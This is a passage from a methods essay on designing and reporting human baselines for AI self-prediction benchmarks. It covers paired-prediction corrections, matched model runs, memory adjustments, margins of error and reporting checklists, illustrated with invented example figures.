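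The ethical dilemma test includes a control that human studies could copy. A model might predict its considered choice correctly only because that choice matches its first instinct, so the researchers also recorded its quick answer. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched its considered choices more closely than its quick answers did. In a paired study of people, the equivalent control is the predictor's own answer. If her predictions match her partner's answers no better than her own answers do, she may be assuming that her partner thinks as she does.

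Heads-Up is the closest of the four to a task for two people, but it hardly distinguishes between models. All ten named models scored above 90%, and GPT-4o scored 99.2%. Almost any competent reader can guess the word from ten clues, whoever wrote them. The results also include an unexplained "Self Introspection" line, with 94.4% on Heads-Up. If this is the average for models reading their own clues, it gives no sign of an advantage, since the named models averaged 95.3%.

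A version for people should therefore show one clue at a time and record how many the predictor needs. The same clues can go to a friend of the writer and to a stranger, so that the quality of the clues doesn't affect the comparison. If friends need 2.1 clues on average and strangers need 3.0, something in the clues is easier for friends to understand. The writer could also try to guess the word from her own clues several weeks later, but she might remember it.

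### What an advantage over outsiders would show

Singh and colleagues argue that a self-prediction advantage isn't enough to establish introspection in a strong sense. They require the model's report to depend on something an outsider can't work out from the input (privileged access) and to come from a representation of the model's own internal states. A model that predicts the second letter of its answer by simulating the answer and reading off the letter has privileged access, but it has only done the original task and one more step. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning may create a mechanism for the particular task rather than reveal a general ability.

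This objection matters less for a human baseline that measures how well people anticipate their answers, because simulating an answer is a legitimate way to anticipate it. The objection becomes important if someone uses the score to claim that people or models observe their own thought processes.

Singh and colleagues studied other kinds of test, but one of their experiments shows why a study needs a very simple outsider. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models read a false statement, such as one giving Rome as the capital of France, and then had to predict a label derived from how they internally processed its conflict with the truth. Llama 3 70B chose correctly among three labels 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only representations of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time, so the task didn't require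 access to the model's internal processing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues turn this idea into a definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. In a study of people, one of the outsider processes that needs the least computation is predicting a person's choice from a table of how often people choose each option.

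### Scoring well without knowing the partner

Suppose that 50% of people choose option A on a question, 20% choose B, 20% choose C and 10% choose D. The chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is:

0.50² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.34

They differ the other 66% of the time, which is the neutral rate. A predictor who wants to avoid her partner's answer can choose D, which differs from it 90% of the time. Her normalised lift is then (0.90 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or 0.71. She can get this score with only a good idea of which answer is unpopular, without knowing anything about herself or her partner.

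| Predictor's strategy | Differs from partner's answer | Normalised lift |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her own answer | 66% | 0 |
| Picks at random | 75% | 0.26 |
| Picks the rarest option | 90% | 0.71 |
| Knows her partner's answer | 100% | 1 |

The normalised lift from a pair is also on a different scale from one person's lift in a delayed retest of the Second Chance Game. If people change 20% of their answers in the neutral condition of a retest, a rate of 90% under instruction gives a lift of 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.88. The same 90% gives only 0.71 in a pair, because two people differ more often even without the instruction. A researcher comparing the two lifts could mistake this difference in scale for self-knowledge.

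Human partners also differ from each other, whereas two sessions of the same model have the same training and tendencies. A human predictor's score therefore partly reflects how well she guesses what most people would say, and she could do well or badly at this regardless of how well she knows herself.

### Subtracting what group frequencies predict

The researcher can measure how well a rule based only on group frequencies would do, and then give the predictor credit for whatever she adds:

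corrected score = (predictor's success − rule's success) ÷ (1 − rule's success)

In the avoidance task, the rule always picks the rarest option, which avoids the partner's answer 90% of the time on questions like the one above. A predictor who avoids it 93% of the time has a normalised lift of 0.79, but a corrected score of only (0.93 − 0.90) ÷ 0.10 = 0.30. In the prediction task, the rule always picks the most common option and is right 50% of the time. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20.

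Prediction is usually the better task because the rule scores further below 100% on it than on avoidance. With 40 questions, the standard error of the corrected score is about 0.15 for the predictor who is right 60% of the time and about 0.40 for the one who avoids her partner's answer 93% of the time. An error of 0.40 is too large to conclude anything about a single pair, although averaging over many pairs would reduce it.

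The rule's success rate varies by question. If all four options are equally popular, the most common option matches the partner's answer only 25% of the time, and the rarest differs from it only 75% of the time. The researcher should therefore find the rule's choice for each question, then average its success rate over all questions.

The frequencies should come from people outside the pair, preferably a large separate group. With ten people, there is a 35% chance that none picks an option that 10% of the population would pick. If none does, and the researcher uses the same ten answers to choose the rarest option and to test the rule, the rule will appear to succeed every time.

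A predictor who knows her partner well can still score below the rule, because she may not know which answers are popular. One solution is to show every predictor the percentage of people who chose each answer. She can then add what she knows about her partner, although some predictors will just follow the majority.

Another solution is to compare each predictor's predictions with the answers of people she wasn't predicting. If her predictions match her partner's answers 60% of the time and other participants' answers 48% of the time, the 12-point difference is specific to her partner. It still includes anything she inferred from her partner's age, job or politics, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of personal acquaintance should use other participants whose backgrounds are similar to the partner's.

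### Is a partner's score a lower bound?

Someone could accept these corrections and still argue that a partner's score is a lower bound on self-prediction. A person knows most of what her friend knows about her, and she also knows her own thoughts. If the friend can predict 60% of her answers, she should be able to predict at least 60% herself.

Research on self-knowledge gives several reasons to doubt this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explain their behaviour with general theories, such as that a bad night's sleep makes people irritable. Observers can use the same theories, so their explanations should be about as accurate as the person's own. Critics objected to the statistics in some of the supporting studies, and a reanalysis of one study found evidence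 that participants did have access to their mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson's argument, even if correct, is about whether people know why they do things. A person may not know why she prefers option B and still correctly predict that she will choose it. Their argument is therefore more relevant to a benchmark that asks a model to explain its choices than to one that asks it to predict them.

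Personality research tests the lower-bound claim more directly. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl first documented how strongly people believe that they are the best experts on themselves. They then compared people's own and others' ratings of their daily behaviour with measurements of that behaviour in real life. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people are better judges of their own traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, while others are better judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable. The study gave a range of tasks to 165 volunteers, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). In a project report on this line of research, Vazire concluded that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

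The results for desirable traits are a particular problem for the lower-bound claim. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that people's views of their own intelligence and beauty were almost unrelated to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others did the opposite. People close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves, but still rated the more intelligent and beautiful people above the rest. Vazire and Carlson attribute such blind spots partly to a lack of information and partly to motives that distort how people see themselves.

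The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found that people overestimated how likely they were to act generously, but were more realistic about their peers. In later work, they found that self-predictions were nevertheless better at distinguishing people who would do something from those who wouldn't.

Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Of 100 people, 40 will give to a charity, but 80 predict that they will, including all 40 who do. Their predictions are right for 60 people, but they overestimate the total by 40. Outsiders correctly predict that 40 will give but choose the names at random, so on average they are right about only 52 people. The outsiders therefore score better than the self-predictors on the total but worse on individual predictions.

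A partner's score is therefore not a safe lower bound on how well a person would predict her own answers. The bound is more plausible for neutral quiz questions than for questions about intelligence or generosity, because a person can reread a quiz question and see which answer comes to mind, and has little reason to deceive herself about it. But these personality studies didn't use quiz questions, so a researcher would have to measure self-prediction on such questions to find out.

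### Using the pair as an outsider comparison

A paired score is most useful alongside a self-prediction score for the same questions. Suppose a study has these invented results:

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Stranger | 48% |
| Rule that picks the most common answer | 50% |
| Close friend | 60% |
| The person herself | 78% |

The friend's 60% shows how much of the person's score someone else could achieve from general knowledge and from knowing her. The remaining 18 points could come from access to her own thoughts, or from remembering a prediction she made earlier, which the friend can't do. The self-prediction part of the study therefore still needs a delay and the checks for memory. If she had scored 61%, there would be little sign that she knew more about her answers than her friend did.

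Comparing people's predictions of their own answers with an outsider's predictions requires an outsider who can predict well. A stranger who sees only the question would leave a gap of 30 points and make self-knowledge look more important than it is. It is better to include friends, show them some of the person's earlier answers and pay them for correct predictions. The researcher should also record how long each friend has known the person, because "friend" could mean a colleague of two months or a spouse of thirty years.

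A paired score can also serve by itself as a human baseline when the benchmark requires a model to predict or communicate with a different model. One person predicting another is then a natural human equivalent, since the task itself requires a different partner.

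## Comparing people with models and reporting the result

All the designs described so far give people a different test from the one models take, so a difference in scores can come from the tests as well as the test-takers. A matched model run, in which a model takes the version that people took, helps to separate these two causes.

### The matched model run

Two kinds of test-taker and two versions of the test make four combinations. The table uses the invented lifts from the earlier example.

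| | Original test | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| People | Missing | 0.80 |

The scores in the right-hand column come from the same test, so they are the ones to compare. The top row shows how much the changes to the test affect the model. The human score on the original is always missing because people cannot take that test as written.

Subtracting the 0.02 that the changes added to the model's lift gives an estimate of 0.78 for people on the original benchmark. This estimate assumes that the changes affect people and models equally, but they may not even affect two models equally. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* It involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the test-taker picks a single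 answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the test-taker has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

o1 scored 24 points lower on the harder format and o3 only 15 points lower, although slightly different questions may explain some of this. If one change of format can affect two models from the same company so differently, the change in a model's score is a poor guide to how much people's scores would change. The format also matters for comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues' chart puts human scores from the harder version next to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from the easier one, as they acknowledge in the caption. A matched comparison would have tested Gemini on the harder version too.

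Researchers can test some of the changes directly on people. In a three-week retest of the Second Chance Game, they could show half the participants the original message that their first answer was incorrect, and the other half the plain instruction to choose a different answer. If the first group's lift is 0.74 and the second group's is 0.80, the message lowers human scores by 0.06. Most other features of the original, such as the harder questions, can be tested the same way. The only feature researchers can't restore for people is the complete absence of memory.

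The matched run should copy the human experiment in detail, with the same questions, the same random split between conditions and the same wording. The experimenter should record one sampled answer per question, as with a person, rather than the model's most probable answer. A sentence such as "You answered this question three weeks ago" is false for a model, so it is worth repeating the test with "earlier" in place of "three weeks ago". Testing several models is also useful, because one may react unusually.

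### Giving the model its first answer

The opposite repair is to leave people's memories alone and give the model a record of what it answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that this can greatly change a model's behaviour. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. It chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then got a second prompt that either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could then keep or change its answer.

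| Advice | Changed when first answer was hidden | Changed when first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All three kinds, averaged | 32.5% | 13.1% |

With blank advice, the model never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one roughly 12% of the time. The condition with blank advice and a hidden answer works like the neutral condition in the Second Chance Game. Kumaran and colleagues point out that this condition would be impossible to run with human participants.

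The model did more than copy the visible answer. In a much easier task, identifying which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own. The effect also nearly disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Anyone who gives a model a record therefore has to label the answer as the model's own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. These models are old, so a researcher should check the effect again on the model under test.

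A full record suits tasks people normally do with their memories intact, such as deciding whether to take advice an hour after giving an opinion. A full record would defeat the purpose of the Second Chance Game, but a partial one could be useful there. If people remember about 20% of their first answers after three weeks, the experimenter could show the model its first answers to a random 20% of the questions.

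Suppose a model without any record changes 52% of its answers under instruction and 20% in the neutral condition, which gives a lift of 0.40. If it always uses the record when it has one, its rates become:

instructed rate = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.52 = 61.6%

neutral rate = 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%

The model's lift rises to 0.456 ÷ 0.84, or 0.54. In the earlier example, people with a true lift of 0.57 scored 0.68 because they remembered a fifth of their answers. Their score is 0.28 above the model's original 0.40 but only 0.14 above 0.54, which is much closer to the true difference of 0.17. Nobody seems to have tried this adjustment. It depends on a good estimate of how much people remember, so the researcher would need to repeat it with low and high estimates. For example, the model would score 0.46 with records for 8% of questions and 0.59 with records for 27%.

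### Instructions, practice, incentives and tools

People and models may get different preparation even when they get the same questions. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a comparison in which people had appeared to be better than models at complicated grammar. In the hardest sentences, a singular noun sits between two plural ones, as in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters". The test-taker has to continue with "interrupts" rather than "interrupt", because the verb's subject is "the boy".

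The people in the original study had done 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, and received feedback after each trial throughout the experiment. The models had received no instructions or examples. Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, with and without a few correct sentences before each question. The table shows its error rate on the hardest sentences.

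| Sentences before the question | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Two | 19.2% |
| Eight | 15.8% |

The two sentences given to Chinchilla as help were easier than the test items and shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with them. With just these two sentences, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the trained people in every condition. A model with a tenth as many parameters also beat the trained people. The original gap between people and models had come largely from the difference in preparation.

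Lampinen then reanalysed the human data. The first time people saw the hardest type of sentence after their training, they did not do clearly better than chance. They may have improved with further exposure, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.063) because the study had only 55 people, who each saw that type five times. People too might have looked much less capable without any preparation.

The new comparison still isn't exact. People looked for mistakes in Italian sentences, while the model chose the next verb in English ones. Chinchilla was also trained only to continue text, so a prompt without examples did little to show that the task was a grammar test. Newer models that follow instructions may gain less from examples, but Lampinen's general advice makes sense. If people get examples or practice, the model should too, and if the experimenter refined the human instructions in a pilot, the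 model's prompt should be refined in a similar way. Lampinen also recommends testing several prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them, and leaving out examples that make the task too easy.

Practice questions for the Second Chance Game need earlier answers too, so participants could answer four extra questions in the first session and practise on them just before the game. The matched model run would include four worked examples in the prompt, each showing the model's first answer and a different second answer. The examples would explain the task without revealing the model's first answers to the test questions.

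Incentives are harder to match. Only people can spend a 10-cent bonus, but mentioning it may still affect what a model chooses. The matched run should therefore include the sentence about the bonus, and a second run without it would show whether it matters. Penalties may also affect people and models differently. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave 12 models and 460 people seven tasks about judging and acting on uncertainty. People tended to be loss-averse, caring more about avoiding losses than making equal gains, while models tended to be overconfident. If a game deducts points for wrong answers, people could therefore score lower because they are cautious, and models because they are reckless. How often each group declined to answer is worth reporting alongside the total score.

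Matching the model's tools to people's mostly means disabling some of them. If people can't search the web, the model shouldn't be able to either. If they can make notes, the model should be able to write out its reasoning. Time has no obvious equivalent, since a model can produce pages of reasoning in the 45 seconds a person spends on a question. The simplest solution is to test the model with and without thinking and report both scores.

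### How precise the human score is

A large number of answers can make a human baseline look more precise than it is. Suppose 40 people each answer 30 questions and get 70% right overall. If all 1,200 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,200) = 2.6 percentage points

But answers from the same person aren't independent, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get another right. Write ρ for the correlation between two answers from the same person and k for the number of questions each person answers. The 1,200 answers then carry as much information as this many independent ones:

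effective number = total answers ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, the effective number is about 308, and the margin grows to 5.1 points. A correlation of 0.1 here means that people's true scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is plausible for a general-knowledge test.

The researcher can calculate the standard error without estimating the correlation, by dividing the standard deviation of the 40 people's scores by √40. In this example the scores would have a standard deviation of about 16.5 points, which gives a standard error of 2.6 and the same margin of 5.1.

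It helps more to add people than to add questions. These designs all collect 1,200 answers with the same correlation.

| People | Questions each | Effective number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 174 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 30 | 308 | 5.1 points |
| 80 | 15 | 500 | 4.0 points |

With only 40 people, even an unlimited number of questions would leave a margin of 4.5 points.

If the 30 questions are a random sample from a much larger benchmark, the choice of questions adds further uncertainty, because a different sample might have been easier or harder. Suppose the share of people who can answer a question has a standard deviation of 15 points across the benchmark. The standard error from sampling questions is then 15 ÷ √30 = 2.7 points. Combining it with the 2.6 from sampling people gives √(2.7² + 2.6²) = 3.8, and the margin becomes about 7.4 points. A researcher who makes claims only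 about these 30 questions can leave out the error from sampling questions. If she picked the questions by hand, she cannot use a formula to estimate how well they represent the rest of the benchmark.

When the model answers the same questions as people, some of the uncertainty from sampling questions cancels out, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Suppose the model scores 76%, which is 6 points above people, and its lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across the 30 questions. The standard error from sampling questions is then 10 ÷ √30 = 1.8 points. Combined with the 2.6 points from sampling people, this gives a margin of error of about 6.2 points, assuming enough runs to make the model's own random variation negligible, so the 6-point lead could still be due to chance.

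Researchers must choose between two ways to average normalised lift. Suppose one participant changes 10% of her answers in the neutral condition and 82% under instruction, for a lift of 0.80. Another changes 60% and 68%, for a lift of 0.20. The average of their individual lifts is 0.50. If the researcher pools their answers first, the rates are 35% and 75%, and the lift is 0.62. The average of individual lifts describes the typical person, so it is the better comparison for a single model, but it becomes unstable when people answer only a few questions each. With either method, the researcher can find the margin by drawing a new group at random from the participants, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the lift. The middle 95% of the results from several thousand repetitions form the interval.

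### Combining designs whose errors differ

None of these margins include bias. Memory can push every participant's score in the same direction, and recruiting more people won't correct that. Combining two designs can help if their main errors run in opposite directions.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how consistently people answer survey questions when their opinions haven't changed. When the researcher repeats the questions in disguised form on the same day, people give the same answer 86% of the time. This is probably too high because some of them remember their first answers. When the researcher retests them after four months, they give the same answer 74% of the time, which is probably too low because some have changed their minds. The researcher can report that consistency is likely between 74% and 86%. If each figure has a margin of error of 4 points, the range should extend from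 70% to 90%.

This range is a judgement rather than a true bound. Tiredness in a long session could make the same-day figure too low, and people may still remember some answers after four months, which would make the later figure too high. A true bound needs an argument that the answer can't lie outside it. The earlier range for getting at least one of four attempts right has one, so only sampling error could put the answer outside that range.

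Designs are less useful together when their errors run in the same direction. Lifts of 0.70 after two weeks and 0.68 after three don't confirm each other if participants remember answers in both. The designs also have to estimate the same quantity. A lift from pairs of people is on a different scale from a lift from retests, so the two can't form the ends of a range. The midpoint of a range isn't necessarily the best estimate, because one error may be much larger than the other.

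A wide range can still settle a comparison. If people's lift is probably between 0.51 and 0.68, a model with 0.40 on the matched test is below the whole range. A model with 0.60 is inside it, and the researcher should say that the study doesn't show which is better.

### What to report

Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that draws on the checklist, summarises their advice. Researchers should calculate how many people they need to detect a difference that matters, report comparable statistics and uncertainty for people and models, and give participants enough time, suitable tools and a good incentive. They should also disclose when they shortened or changed the test for people, because that can make the scores less comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists the checklist among other guidance on AI evaluation, including Miller's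 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

STREAM states that much of its standard also applies outside chemistry and biology. The standard sets minimum requirements for a report and further requirements for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
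| Conditions | Time limit and permitted resources | What motivated participants, and time spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline | A brief reason and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason, and the main uncertainties of the comparison |

These details have to appear in the model's own report even if someone else collected the baseline. Developers have not always provided them. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, all of which included a form of the virology test. Google DeepMind's report had confidence intervals for the model but no human score, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers of any one of these reports couldn't judge whether a gap between the model and people was larger than chance could explain.

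A report of an adapted baseline also needs to state the target quantity, every change to the test, the evidence about memory and the result of the matched model run. Publishing each participant's answers is valuable too. Lampinen could check how people did on their first encounter with the hardest sentences only because the original researchers shared their data. Petrova and colleagues have released their human data, the models' answers and the scoring code.

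A statement for the Second Chance Game might read as follows, with invented results:

Of 84 adults from an online panel who began an adapted version of the Second Chance Game, 60 finished it. They answered 80 four-option questions. Three weeks later, they answered 40 of them again as well as they could and tried to change their answers to the other 40. The rules barred web searches and AI tools. Participants received a fixed fee plus 10 cents for each correct answer or, when told to change their answers, each changed one. Their average normalised lift was 0.68 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.74). They may have remembered up to 27% of their first answers, and correcting for this would lower the lift to 0.51. Dropout and learning between sessions could also have affected it. When participants changed an answer as instructed, they picked their recorded second choice 58% of the time, compared with 33%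 for random picks. Model X had a lift of 0.42 with the same questions and wording, and 0.40 on the original test, which has no human score.

The sentence about second choices is essential. With a neutral change rate of 24%, someone who responded to the instruction by picking at random would have a lift of 0.67, almost the same as the participants'.

When there is no human baseline, STREAM expects most valid reasons to be of two kinds. A baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or weaker models already far exceed human experts. Neither excuse fits the Second Chance Game well. On the schedule described earlier, paying 84 people for the first session and 60 for the second at $15 an hour would cost about $2,400, and a $30 bonus for finishing would add $1,800. Fees and staff time would come on top, but this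 is affordable for most research groups. A developer that hasn't run the study could therefore write:

> This evaluation has no human baseline. People can't take the test as written because they remember their first answers, and the developer has not tested people on an adapted version. Choosing at random would give a lift of 0.69 at this model's neutral change rate of 20%. That figure is a reference point for the scoring rule, not an estimate of human performance.
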